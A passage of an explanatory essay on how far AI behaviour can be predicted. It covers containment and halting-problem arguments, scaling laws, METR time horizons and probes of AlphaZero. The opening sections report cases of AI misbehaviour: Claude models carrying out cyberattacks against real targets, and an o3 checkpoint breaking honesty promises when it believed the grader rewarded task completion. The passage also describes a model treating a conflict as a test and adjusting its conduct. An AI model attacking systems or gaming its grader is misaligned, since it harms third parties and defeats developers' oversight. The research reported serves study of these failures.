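None of the three shows how often this happens in ordinary use. Anthropic thinks the conduct in its four incidents is unlikely in ordinary use because customers do not normally tell Claude to carry out a cyberattack. It adds that Claude never tried to conceal what it had done and sometimes tried to stop the task. But Claude's mistaken belief that it was in a simulation can't fully explain its conduct. When the researchers edited one transcript to make it clearer that the targets were real, Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater risk of harm and still attacked.

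After the October report, Anthropic switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that new monitoring tools worked reliably. It also began changing its training to make such behaviour less likely. Rijo reports that the new tools blocked every case in the report, but people had already found these cases, as with AlphaZero's 100 positions.

### Siding with the grader

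During reinforcement learning, an automated grader often scores a language model's answers. If the model learns to predict what the grader will reward and to produce that, it may look perfectly behaved, because the grader usually rewards what the developers intended. Its good behaviour would then depend on its predictions about the grader.

To measure reward-seeking, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research changed a model's beliefs about what its grader and OpenAI's leadership wanted (*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, 2026). They trained two copies of the model on different sets of invented documents. One set implied that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other implied the reverse. The researchers used documents because a model might disbelieve a strange claim in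 its instructions or recognise it as a test. Both copies then worked on coding problems in which they had promised a supervisor to be honest but could complete the task only by breaking that promise.

The researchers did this with versions of OpenAI's o3 from early and late in one training run. The table shows how often each version broke its promise, based on about 300 trials per figure.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
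|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version was therefore honest or dishonest largely depending on what it thought would earn reward, and it often stated that choice explicitly in its written reasoning. This is much closer to intention in Ward and colleagues' sense than anything in the bargaining transcripts, because when the researchers changed the supposed reason for the behaviour, the behaviour changed too.

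Højmark and colleagues have some evidence that the late version had not merely become better at absorbing documents. It comes from 14 coding evaluations in which the documents described preferences about style, such as which kind of quotation mark to use. As training went on, the model sided more with the grader against other authorities. The results changed comparatively little when the documents set two authorities against each other and neither was a grader.

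The o3 run had no safety training, so these figures do not describe the model that OpenAI released. The trend was also stronger on some tasks than on others. A model that recognises the set-up can also make the measurement unreliable. In an example the researchers picked out, GPT-5.5 treated the conflict between users and grader as a test and wrote the code the way the users wanted. However, deliberately training the open model gpt-oss-120b to cheat raised its average shift towards the grader from 33 to 86 points.

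### Which habits spread

Højmark and colleagues expect reward-seeking to increase as companies do more reinforcement learning, because following the grader earns reward in many kinds of task. If so, training on more varied tasks might also encourage reward-seeking, even with the same amount of computing.

A developer who adds new types of task to get rid of narrow tricks may encourage a broader one, such as studying the grader. Suppose a narrow trick raises the reward by 0.5 in one type of task and does nothing in the others, while studying the grader raises it by 0.1 in every type. If training uses only the first type, the narrow trick raises the reward five times as much as studying the grader. If training uses ten types equally often, the narrow trick raises the reward by an average of 0.05, half as much as studying the grader.

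*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) borrows an idea from population genetics and tests it on much milder habits. Its formula for how a behaviour changes with each batch of training is

Δθ = κη · π · Ā

where θ is the strength of the tendency, π is how common the behaviour is at the start, Ā is how much more reward it earns than the alternatives, and κη is a constant for the training recipe. A habit that appears in 1 per cent of answers and has an advantage of 0.5 gets a push of 0.005 times the constant. One that appears in 20 per cent and has an advantage of only 0.1 gets 0.02, so at first it spreads four times as fast. Common habits can win this way over better ones.

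A related equation uses the spread of scores within a group of answers to predict how fast the reward will rise, since the model learns nothing from a group whose answers all score the same. The developers set the equation's constant from a single run and compared predicted with actual gains across 318 runs. The correlation was 0.79, so the predictions accounted for about 62 per cent of the variation. They also used such forecasts to design filters and reward changes meant to curb unwanted habits, including filling answers with templates and needless formatting.

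This is good evidence that people can foresee some kinds of behaviour before training produces them. Whether the formula works as well for deception is untested. It also needs two measurements that may be hard to get, because someone has to think of the behaviour before counting it, and the behaviour has to appear at least occasionally in the starting model. A count of seekers riding on boxes before training, for example, would almost certainly have been zero.

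## Is it impossible in principle to predict a system smarter than its makers?

Nobody at OpenAI foresaw that agents would surf on boxes, but this does not prove that the behavior was unforeseeable. Some writers make the stronger claim that some AI behavior cannot be predicted even in principle. Aguirre calls AI systems "inherently unpredictable", and Yampolskiy offers a proof that people cannot fully predict a superintelligence, a system smarter than any person. He concludes that completely safe AI will never be possible. Other researchers reach a similar conclusion from the mathematics of computation.

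### Yampolskiy's proof

Yampolskiy starts by assuming that a person can accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions, and then derives a contradiction:

1. Anyone who can predict all of a system's decisions can make the same decisions.
2. Anyone who can make the same decisions is as smart as the system.
3. A superintelligence is, by definition, smarter than any person.
4. Therefore no person can predict all of a superintelligence's decisions.

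Chess makes the idea easier to see. Anyone who knew where Deep Blue would move could play as well as Deep Blue by making those moves, as Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* points out. (Arbital was a website of explanatory articles, and the principle is named after the novelist Vernor Vinge.)

The proof shows only that no one can predict all of a smarter system's actions. Suppose an expert can guess 90 per cent of a program's moves. She will get every move of a 40-move game right only 1.5 per cent of the time (0.9⁴⁰), and one wrong guess at a critical moment could lose her the game. She can therefore be a much weaker player than the program and still predict most of what it does. But the moves she misses are likely to include the ones that make the program stronger than she is.

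The second step is the weakest. Someone with a copy of AlphaZero can run it on a chess position and see its move without knowing how a knight moves. A program that lost to amateurs beat KataGo with ring attacks, predicting KataGo's replies in much the same way. A defender of the proof could answer that a person with a copy is, in effect, as smart as the system. But then the third step fails, because the definition compares a superintelligence with a person alone.

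A reader commenting below the Arbital article asks whether a person could work through Deep Blue's calculations on paper. In principle, a person could also predict AlphaZero's moves correctly this way, but not in time for the game. If one use of its network takes a billion multiplications and a person can do one per second, the 800 simulations that AlphaZero ran for each training move would take about 25,000 years by hand.

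A more practical limitation of running a copy is that it needs the same input as the original, including any random numbers. In chess the input is mainly the position, but for an agent that browses the web, it may include pages that nobody has written yet.

People can sometimes judge a decision they did not predict, because checking an answer can be much easier than finding one. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had produced with Claude. The hypothesis was a 167-year-old conjecture about a function that mathematicians use to study prime numbers. The proof ran to 17 million lines of code for the proof checker Lean. *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026) reports that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version passed 250,000 pages.

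Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that one program checked the whole proof in 3 minutes and 15 seconds. The day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct. Experts had to check that the two lines of code that state the theorem meant what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis, but they did not have to predict, or even read, the millions of lines that proved it.

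If we can check a system's output, being unable to predict it is less reason to think the system is unsafe. But we can do this only for some decisions. A computer can check a proof, for example, but no similar test exists for whether a business plan will harm anyone.

Arbital's version of the principle avoids most of these objections because it applies only to predicting exact moves "without machine aid", in domains too complicated for perfect play. It therefore doesn't apply to noughts and crosses, which people can learn to play perfectly. Yampolskiy's argument still supports the narrower claim that, in a complicated domain, people cannot rely on unaided thought to predict exactly what a more capable system will do.

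That claim is about a system's acts, and it leaves room for other predictions. Yampolskiy himself quotes the physicist Michael Nielsen, who argues that the laws of physics would still let people rule out some possibilities in a world dominated by AI. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, gives the example of a novice who can't imagine everything a strong chess program might do on the board but knows it won't knock the board over.

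### Sure of the result, unsure of the moves

Vinge once tried to write a story about the first human with artificially amplified intelligence. As Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* recounts, the editor John Campbell rejected it with the words "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." An author can write that a much cleverer character's brilliant plan succeeds, but can't write down the plan itself.

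Yudkowsky (2008), in *Belief in Intelligence*, compares this to being driven to the airport in an unfamiliar city. The passenger cannot predict whether the driver will turn left or right at any junction, but can predict that they will reach the airport. To predict this, the passenger needs to know that the driver wants to get there and is able to, but not where the journey starts.

Chess ratings put numbers on this sort of prediction. If one player's rating is D points higher than another's, the standard formula for the stronger player's expected score per game is

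1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. A lead of 400 points gives 1/(1 + 0.1), or about 0.91. Over 100 games, the stronger player should therefore score about 91 points, perhaps from 91 wins and 9 losses, or from 82 wins and 18 draws. With a lead of 800 points, the expected score rises to 0.99.

This formula uses only the difference in ratings, not the position on the board, so it can't help anyone guess the next move. As the difference grows, the result becomes more certain, but the weaker player will usually find the stronger player's moves harder to guess.

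Ratings can mislead when the opponent is unusual, as when KataGo lost to the ring attack. The forecast also depends on knowing what the system is trying to achieve. A driver who secretly wanted the passenger to miss the flight could take turns that looked just as plausible. The simulated robot arm reliably got its reward by flipping a Lego block, so someone who expected it to earn a high reward by stacking the blocks neatly would have been right only about the reward.

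In a reply to Vinge that Yampolskiy quotes, the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested that people might predict the world after superintelligence from the values its creators would choose to give it. This has the same problem, because it works only if the system ends up with those values.

### One method for every program

The mathematical argument goes back to Alan Turing, who proved in 1936 that no program can decide, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop or run forever. This question is known as the halting problem.

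To see why, suppose such a checker existed. A programmer could write a program that runs the checker on its own code and then does the opposite of what it predicts, running forever if the prediction is that it will stop and stopping if the prediction is that it will run forever. The checker is wrong either way, so it cannot exist. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) applies the same argument to safety, using a program that runs a safety checker on itself and misbehaves if the checker approves it.

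Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends Turing's result to any property of what a program computes, provided that some programs have the property and others lack it. No single method can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has such a property. The theorem doesn't cover facts about the code itself, such as how many lines it has, which are easy to check.

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, use this approach to argue that no algorithm can reliably prevent a superintelligence from harming people. They imagine a program with two instructions:

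1. Run program T on input I.
2. Do something that harms people.

The program reaches the second instruction only if T stops. A perfect test for harm would therefore reveal whether T stops on I, for every T and I, and Turing proved that no such test can exist. Alfonseca and colleagues apply this result to a superintelligence by assuming that it can run any program on any input.

*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from CSER, a Cambridge research centre that studies existential risks, accepts the theorem but disputes what follows from it. No method can prove or disprove every mathematical statement, but people can still prove Pythagoras' theorem. Likewise, no test works for every program, but people can still analyse a particular one, and they can predict exactly what a program will do if it only prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops.

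CSER also questions the assumption that the system can run any program. Developers could build one that doesn't run arbitrary programs, and the problems people want solved are not arbitrary either. Alfonseca and colleagues are less hopeful, arguing that a system useful against epidemics or poverty would need such open-ended inputs that existing verification methods, which work only for restricted programs, would not help.

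This disagreement is about engineering, and the theorem can't settle it. The theorem rules out only a checker that always gives a correct yes or no. Developers could still use a more cautious checker that approves a program only when it finds a proof of safety and rejects everything else. It would reject some harmless programs, including many that nobody knows how to analyse.

Fox (2024) raises a more technical objection. He develops a separate formal theory of traits people might want in a machine, such as being contained or moral, and finds that Rice's theorem cannot in general settle whether an arbitrary machine has a given trait.

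### Small programs and finite machines

Alfonseca and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with very small Turing machines, which are idealised computers that read and write symbols on an endless tape. A machine with five states and two symbols follows a table of just ten entries. The "busy beaver" problem asks for the most steps such a machine can take on a blank tape before stopping. When they wrote, no one knew whether about 40 of the five-state machines would ever stop.

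Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues (2025), in *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value*, have since settled them all. They determined whether each of 181,385,789 machines stops and verified the work with the proof assistant Coq. Of the machines that stop, the longest-running takes 47,176,870 steps. Turing's theorem still holds, because their methods only had to work for this finite list.

Adding two more entries to the table makes the problem much harder, and the six-state case remains unsolved, according to BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)*. Whether one six-state machine, Antihydra, ever stops depends on an open problem about repeatedly applying a simple arithmetic rule. A program that ran Antihydra and then harmed people would be safe only if Antihydra never stops, and nobody knows whether it stops. Even a small program can therefore be hard to predict, although an engineer could refuse to use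 this one.

People can sometimes predict what a program will do without running it. In June 2025, for example, a contributor known as mxdys proved that another six-state machine stops, but only after more steps than any computer could ever carry out. Yampolskiy cites Stephen Wolfram's idea that people cannot predict a program's complex behaviour without running it, which may be true of many programs but can't be true of every aspect of every program. Yampolskiy also cites Israeli and Goldenfeld, who found that some processes can be predictable on a large scale even when nobody can shortcut the calculation of their details.

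Turing's proof also relies on unlimited memory, which no real computer has. A computer with M bits of memory can be in at most 2^M states. If it receives no new input, makes no random choices and is still running after 2^M steps, it must have returned to an earlier state and will repeat itself forever. Anyone who could watch it for that long would know whether it ever stops.

The same reasoning applies to a neural network with a fixed-length input. Melo and colleagues note that L bits of input give 2^L cases, which someone could in principle test in full. But an input of only 40 characters, at eight bits each, has 2³²⁰ or about 10⁹⁶ possibilities. Melo and colleagues suggest about 2⁸⁰ as the most that anyone should call manageable. Proofs about particular programs can sometimes cover many cases at once, which avoids testing each one separately.

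AI agents complicate this further because they run a model repeatedly in a loop. Each use of the model may take a fixed amount of calculation, but the loop might never end. Limiting the number of steps guarantees that the loop ends. Melo and colleagues point out that such a limit also makes other questions about the agent answerable in principle, though it doesn't make the agent safe.

Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, quotes Yudkowsky's distinction between two meanings of "impossible". One is that someone has proved a thing can't be done, given certain assumptions. The other is "I can't see any way to do that." A perfect test for every possible program is impossible in the first sense. The theorems don't rule out such a test for a particular AI system running on a real computer, where the difficulty is of the second kind. Yampolskiy grants that people can fully verify a fixed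 noughts-and-crosses program from its source code. Large neural networks are vastly harder to verify, but not because of the halting problem.

### Two measures of surprise

If prediction is a matter of degree, it helps to measure how badly a forecast missed. The simplest measure, called surprisal, depends only on the probability p that the forecaster gave to what happened:

−log₂ p

Surprisal is measured in bits. An event with a probability of one half has a surprisal of 1 bit. An event with a probability of 1 in 10,000, the figure usually quoted for move 37, has a surprisal of 13.3 bits, which makes it about as surprising as getting heads 13 times in a row. Surprisal depends on the forecaster as well as the system, so the same event would have a surprisal of only 2 bits for someone who had given it a probability of one quarter.

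Yampolskiy suggests measuring unpredictability by Bayesian surprise instead, which is how far an event moves the observer's beliefs. If P(h) is the probability of a hypothesis h before the event d, and P(h | d) is its probability afterwards, the usual formula is

Σ P(h | d) · log₂( P(h | d) / P(h) )

summed over the hypotheses.

An outcome can have high surprisal but zero Bayesian surprise about a particular question. Suppose a machine draws numbers from 1 to 10,000. An observer thinks it is almost certainly fair, but allows a 1 in 1,000 chance that it is stuck on some unknown number. The machine draws 7,306. This draw has 13.3 bits of surprisal, but zero Bayesian surprise about whether the machine is stuck, because a stuck machine was as likely as a fair one to draw that number.

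The machine then draws 7,306 again. Allowing for the chance of a fault, the observer had given this a probability of about 1 in 909, so its surprisal is only 9.8 bits, less than that of the first draw. But the probability that the machine is stuck rises from 0.1 to 91 per cent, and the Bayesian surprise is 8.6 bits, far more than for the first draw.

Bayesian surprise can be lower than surprisal but never higher. By Bayes' rule, P(h | d) / P(h) equals P(d | h) / P(d), which can't exceed 1 / P(d) because P(d | h) can't be more than 1. An observer may therefore learn nothing from a rare event, but can't learn much from an event they fully expected.

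In a thought experiment from Arbital, a chess novice writes down a probability for each move Deep Blue might make. Another program, RandomBlue, then chooses its moves at random using those probabilities. The novice has the same expectations about either program's next move, but very different expectations about who will win.

Suppose the novice gives Deep Blue a 90 per cent chance of winning, and it then plays a move he had given a 1 in 10,000 chance. He should suspect that the move is good for a reason he missed. If he raises Deep Blue's chance of winning to 98 per cent, the move carried 13.3 bits of surprisal but only 0.07 bits of Bayesian surprise about the result. If RandomBlue had played the same move, the surprisal would have been identical, but he should have concluded that the move was probably a blunder. You can't tell from either number whether a surprising move makes the opponent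 more or less likely to win.

This undermines Yampolskiy's proposed rule of thumb that surprise grows in proportion to the difference in intelligence between the system and the person predicting it. A program that picks uniformly at random among 20 legal moves produces 4.3 bits of surprisal per move for anyone who knows how it works, however intelligent they are. If the novice's probabilities are well calibrated, so that moves he rates at 5 per cent happen 5 per cent of the time, RandomBlue will surprise him as much on average as Deep Blue does, while playing far worse.

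## Can new abilities be forecast before a model has them?

Surprisal also measures how well a language model predicts text. The model gives a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word). Its loss is its average surprisal at the tokens that actually follow, and training lowers it. Developers can often forecast the loss of a model they haven't built yet, but the loss doesn't directly show whether the model can do what people want, such as add up figures or write software.

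### Scaling laws

A scaling law is a formula that links a model's loss to the resources that went into training it. One common form, which Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) give in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, is

L = a/N^α + b/D^β + e

where N is the number of weights, D is the number of tokens in the training text, and the other letters on the right are constants. Developers estimate the constants by training several small models, then calculate the loss of a large one. Training takes about 6ND arithmetic operations, so they can also work out what an improvement will cost.

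If α were 0.3, each tenfold increase in the number of weights would halve the first term. The constant e remains however large the model is, because nobody can predict text perfectly. According to *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022), researchers have traced such curves across more than seven orders of magnitude, a range of over ten million to one.

### The dispute over sudden abilities

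Wei and colleagues collected dozens of tasks on which scores did not improve smoothly as models grew. Small versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on a test of simple arithmetic, but the version with 13 billion weights did much better. In the LaMDA family of models, the jump came at 68 billion. They called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. This definition is narrower than the ordinary one, which covers any behaviour that no designer specified. They concluded that nobody could predict such abilities just by extrapolating from smaller models.

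One example is a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 did no better than guessing, and its developers suggested that the network's design or training objective might be the cause. PaLM, a later model of the same general design, did better than guessing without the changes they had proposed. It had 540 billion weights, about three times as many as GPT-3.

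In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of the jumps came from the way researchers scored the tests. An arithmetic test usually gives no marks for an answer with one wrong digit. When the three gave partial credit instead, the number of correct digits rose gradually as models got larger, Quanta Magazine reports.

To see how the scoring can create a jump, suppose a task has ten steps, every step must be right, and mistakes at different steps are independent. A model that gets each step right with probability p completes the task with probability p¹⁰. The table also gives figures for a task with a hundred steps.

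| Accuracy per step | All 10 steps right | All 100 steps right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.11 | 0.00 |
| 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.00 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.01 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.37 |

Wei and colleagues had already considered this explanation. On six of their tasks, the loss on the correct answers fell while the ordinary scores stayed near zero. They thought the explanation was at best partial, because scores also jumped on multiple-choice tests, where an answer has no steps to get partly right.

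The reply also does not solve the user's problem. Someone who asks for a total needs every digit to be right, so an answer with nine correct digits out of ten is still wrong. For that person, the model goes from nearly useless to fairly dependable as its accuracy per step rises from 0.80 to 0.99.

A forecaster who knows the accuracy per step can calculate when this will happen, but small errors in that accuracy compound over many steps. If the forecast is 0.97 and the true accuracy is 0.95, the predicted score for ten steps will be 0.74 instead of 0.60. The forecaster also has to know what the steps are. When a model adds two numbers, each digit is a step, but nobody has a list of the steps in finding a new proof or talking a customer out of cancelling an order.

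Later work suggests that better scoring does not remove every jump. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tests models on two large multiple-choice exams at intermediate points in their training. The probability the models gave to the correct answer could rise by any amount, but it started to improve markedly only once their loss had fallen below a certain level. This is evidence that scoring does not explain the whole jump, though part of what the models learned at that point may have been how to answer multiple-choice questions. A forecaster would also need to know the critical level before any model had reached it.

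Chance plays a part too. The experiments in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) include training small models to add, repeatedly and with different random starting points. When tested on sums of other lengths, the models fell into separate clusters of good and bad performers, and they still did so under a continuous measure, the model's worst loss on any single token. For abilities like this, the most anyone could forecast is the probability that a training run will produce them. (Bailey raised the same issue about whether a retrained AlphaGo would have found move 37.)

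### Predicting scores from weaker models

Forecasting a task score from the loss has had mixed results. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reanalysed existing data and found that scores closely followed a simple linear law in only 39 per cent of cases. Apparently harmless changes to an experiment could completely change the trend. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) describes tasks on which larger models do worse, and others on which scores fall before they rise. It also cites a more encouraging finding that models trained on the same data have similar abilities when their loss is the same, even if their designs differ.

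A model's score can get worse while its loss falls. Suppose a model raises the probability of the right answer from 0.30 to 0.35, but raises that of one wrong answer from 0.25 to 0.40. The loss falls because the right answer is now more probable, but the model picks the wrong answer and scores worse.

Ruan and colleagues used other test scores instead of the loss. They collected the results of 77 models from 21 families on standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and programming. Three numbers per model were enough to account for about 97 per cent of the variation, and a single number, roughly general ability, accounted for nearly 80 per cent. Within a family, general ability rose in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of the computing used in training. They then predicted scores on harder tasks with

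log( E / (1 − E) ) ≈ β·S + α

where E is the share of answers the model gets wrong, S stands for its three ability numbers, and α and β are constants fitted to weaker models. Because S comes from published test results, the method works even for a model whose developer keeps its computing budget secret.

Suppose each tenfold increase in computing multiplies a model's odds of success by eight. A model that starts with a success rate of 1 per cent will then rise to 7, 39 and 84 per cent. Someone who drew a straight line through the first two scores would expect the next two to be 13 and 19 per cent. The success rate seems to jump suddenly, although the odds grow by the same factor each time.

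This approach precisely predicted GPT-4's performance as an agent, using only models weaker than GPT-3.5. GPT-4 already existed, so the researchers were testing the approach on data they had held back, but they also published their fitted formulas so that they could be tested on future models. Forecasts that start from scores near zero will usually be unreliable. On a test of 100 questions, a score of 1 per cent is one right answer, and a second lucky guess would double the score from which the curve starts.

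*Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) gives developers a more direct method, which predicts accuracy on several popular tests from the training budget. None of these methods can forecast an ability that nobody has thought to test.

### How long a task can a model finish?

METR, a nonprofit organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures ability by the length of the tasks a model can do. People first do the tasks, most of them in software, and METR records how long they take. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains that each model then tries each task about eight times, and METR fits a curve to the results. It can be written as

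1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the time a human expert needs, b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the model's time horizon, the length at which it succeeds half the time. If b were 1, the model would succeed 80 per cent of the time on tasks a quarter as long as h.

METR previously estimated that the time horizon doubled every seven months, which is about 3.3-fold growth a year. By early 2026 it was growing about tenfold a year, according to *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year*, a post that forecast slower progress again in 2026 or 2027. Progress had not slowed by November 2026, when METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) puts the latest horizon at about a working week, for models including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with a doubling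 time of 3.6 months.

The forecast depends heavily on which trend is used. In January 2026, the longest measured horizon was about five hours. A year of growth at the old rate would raise that to about 16 hours, and a year at the new rate would raise it to about 50. That month Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the end of the year. By early March, a new model had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, and she published *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026).

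The horizon is hard to measure. The estimate of 12 hours had a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In its January 2026 update, METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that plausible errors in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time by less than 10 per cent. For example, if every human time is twice as long as METR thought, every horizon doubles and the rate of growth stays the same.

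Making a task ten times longer does not always add the same amount of difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026), a reanalysis of 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, found that tasks that take people 2 minutes were nearly as hard for AI as tasks that take 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. A forecaster who treats these tenfold increases as equal may mistake a stretch of easy progress for a change in the underlying trend.

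The trend mostly describes work that a computer can check. For its November update, METR also asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). In the same month, Hong tested six models on tasks from the work of the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026).

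Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the difference is very large. He compared horizons measured on real work inside OpenAI and Google with estimates for the same models on METR's scale, all at 80 per cent success. The METR-scale estimates were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. The exact ratios are doubtful because Naam inferred the METR figures from a general index of test results and, as critics have objected, some of the real tasks may have been impossible. Even so, a horizon of a week is not a forecast that a model can replace someone for a week.

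### What a low score leaves open

A test score shows what a model did with a particular set of instructions and tools. Unless it had seen the answers or found a loophole, the score is a lower bound on its ability, because someone else may get more out of the same model. (It is not a lower bound on consistency, since models often fail questions that they can sometimes answer.)

The arithmetic results that Wei and colleagues collected show how much the model size needed for a skill can depend on the method used. LaMDA needed 68 billion weights to do three-digit sums when it saw only a few examples in its instructions. Training models to write out the intermediate steps began to help with eight-digit addition at 40 million weights, about 1,700 times fewer.

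Developers can't always discover the gains from a technique by trying it on a small model first. Asking a model to reason in steps before answering worked better than ordinary instructions only once models reached around 100 billion weights. One method of training models to follow instructions made those with 8 billion weights or fewer worse, but improved much larger ones. Other researchers soon got the same benefit from this training in smaller models of a different design, so the size at which a technique starts to work is not fixed.

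Ruan and colleagues could predict how much step-by-step reasoning would help large models from its effect on small ones, but this kind of forecast requires a technique that already exists. For years after a model is built, people may invent better instructions for it, connect it to new tools or train it further, and each change can raise its score. So while one success can prove that a model is able to do a task, repeated failures don't prove that it couldn't do the task with more help.

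### How the forecasts fared

In October 2026, the writer Benjamin Todd checked 18 months of AI forecasts, including his own, and found that nearly everyone had underestimated progress (Todd 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). He reports that superforecasters, who have excellent records on geopolitical questions, and the general public were furthest off. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be slower than it was. The leaders of AI companies were a little too optimistic.

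Todd joined a forecasting panel in August 2025. He predicted that AI would solve 32 per cent of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems with known answers, by the end of 2026, and 97 per cent in 2030. Models reached 40 per cent by the end of 2025 and 94 per cent by September 2026. He also expected AI to score 23 per cent on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026, but models had already reached 53 per cent by the end of 2025.

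Forecasts about open problems in mathematics did worse. A December 2024 survey of more than a thousand AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve something like a Millennium Prize problem. According to Todd, AI solved one of these famous problems in September 2026, about 28 years early. He had given such a result a 7 per cent chance by the end of 2027, and had expected a larger gap between answering difficult questions with known answers and having new ideas.

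He gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often made forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also did not appreciate that a rise from 2 to 4 per cent on a test can represent as much progress as one from 10 to 20. He says his forecasts improved after he corrected both mistakes.

Counting these misses separately overstates the evidence for a permanent bias, because a general speedup in progress would make forecasts about mathematics, programming and revenue all too low. Todd and most others correctly expected no large effects on employment or economic output by now. His estimate of AI companies' revenue for the end of 2026 may turn out too high.

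The speed of progress may depend on what the models can do. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises METR's finding that AI abilities at Anthropic have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the year and a half before. The estimate ranges from 1.3 to 3 times, but METR thinks AI's contribution to the research probably explains most of the increase. Forecasts based on years when people did nearly all the research could therefore underestimate progress, while forecasts based on the past year could overestimate it if AI's contribution runs into a bottleneck.

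AI agents have also improved quickly at paid work. The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) measures how often they complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. When it was introduced in October 2025, the best agent managed 2.5 per cent. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 41.3 per cent, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra had each scored about 21 per cent. A forecast of 21 per cent would have been right for those two leading models but only about half the best model's score.

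## Can looking inside a system show what it will do?

Test scores and trend lines describe an AI system's results, but researchers can also examine the calculation that produces those results from the input. A neural network does this calculation in stages, called layers, and each layer produces a list of intermediate numbers called activations. The weights stay fixed once training ends, but the activations change with the input. AlphaZero's network has 20 main layers with 16,384 activations each. Researchers can record all of them for any chess position, but working out what they mean is difficult.

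### Reading chess concepts from the numbers

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, looked for familiar chess ideas in the network's activations. They used probes, simple formulas each trained to read one fact from those activations. One probe was trained to detect whether the opponent was threatening checkmate on the next move. An ordinary program can work this out from the rules, so the researchers used one to label tens of thousands of positions from human games. The probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a yes or a no. Training changes the probe's weights, not AlphaZero's. The researchers then tested the probe on positions it had not trained on.

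A probe that does well might have computed the answer itself instead of reading it from the network. To check this, McGrath and colleagues also trained probes on the raw board and on an untrained network. If those probes do badly and the probe on the trained network does well, AlphaZero's training must have made the fact easier to read.

They repeated this for every layer and at many stages of the million-step training. Many concepts were hard to read from the network until about step 32,000, then quickly became much easier. They also used human concepts to predict AlphaZero's own estimate of who was winning. Material, the worth of each side's pieces, already helped to predict it at step 2,000. King safety and the mobility of the pieces began to help after step 8,000, and helped much more from step 32,000. AlphaZero never saw a human game, but the relative values it gave the pieces ended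 up close to those people use.

Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and one of the paper's authors, studied games between versions from different stages before seeing these results. He thought the version from step 16,000 evaluated material crudely, and it lost all 100 games to the version from step 32,000. He thought the main improvement by step 64,000 was in king safety. His assessments match the order in which the concepts became important in the network, so the activations were a fair guide to the kind of mistake each version would make.

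These concepts were a much poorer guide to particular moves. When the researchers retrained AlphaZero from a different random start, the concepts developed in much the same way, but the openings it was most likely to choose could change completely. In the Ruy Lopez opening, Black has two replies that many experts consider equally good. Two of four trained networks gave one reply probabilities of 86 and 89 per cent, while the other two gave the alternative 89 and 93 per cent. This supports Bailey's doubt that a retrained AlphaGo would have played move 37.

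A probe can show that a fact is readable from the activations, but not that the network uses it. A longer version of the paper, *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), warns that a probe may have found something that only tends to accompany the concept. For example, a probe for checkmate threats might be responding to an exposed king.

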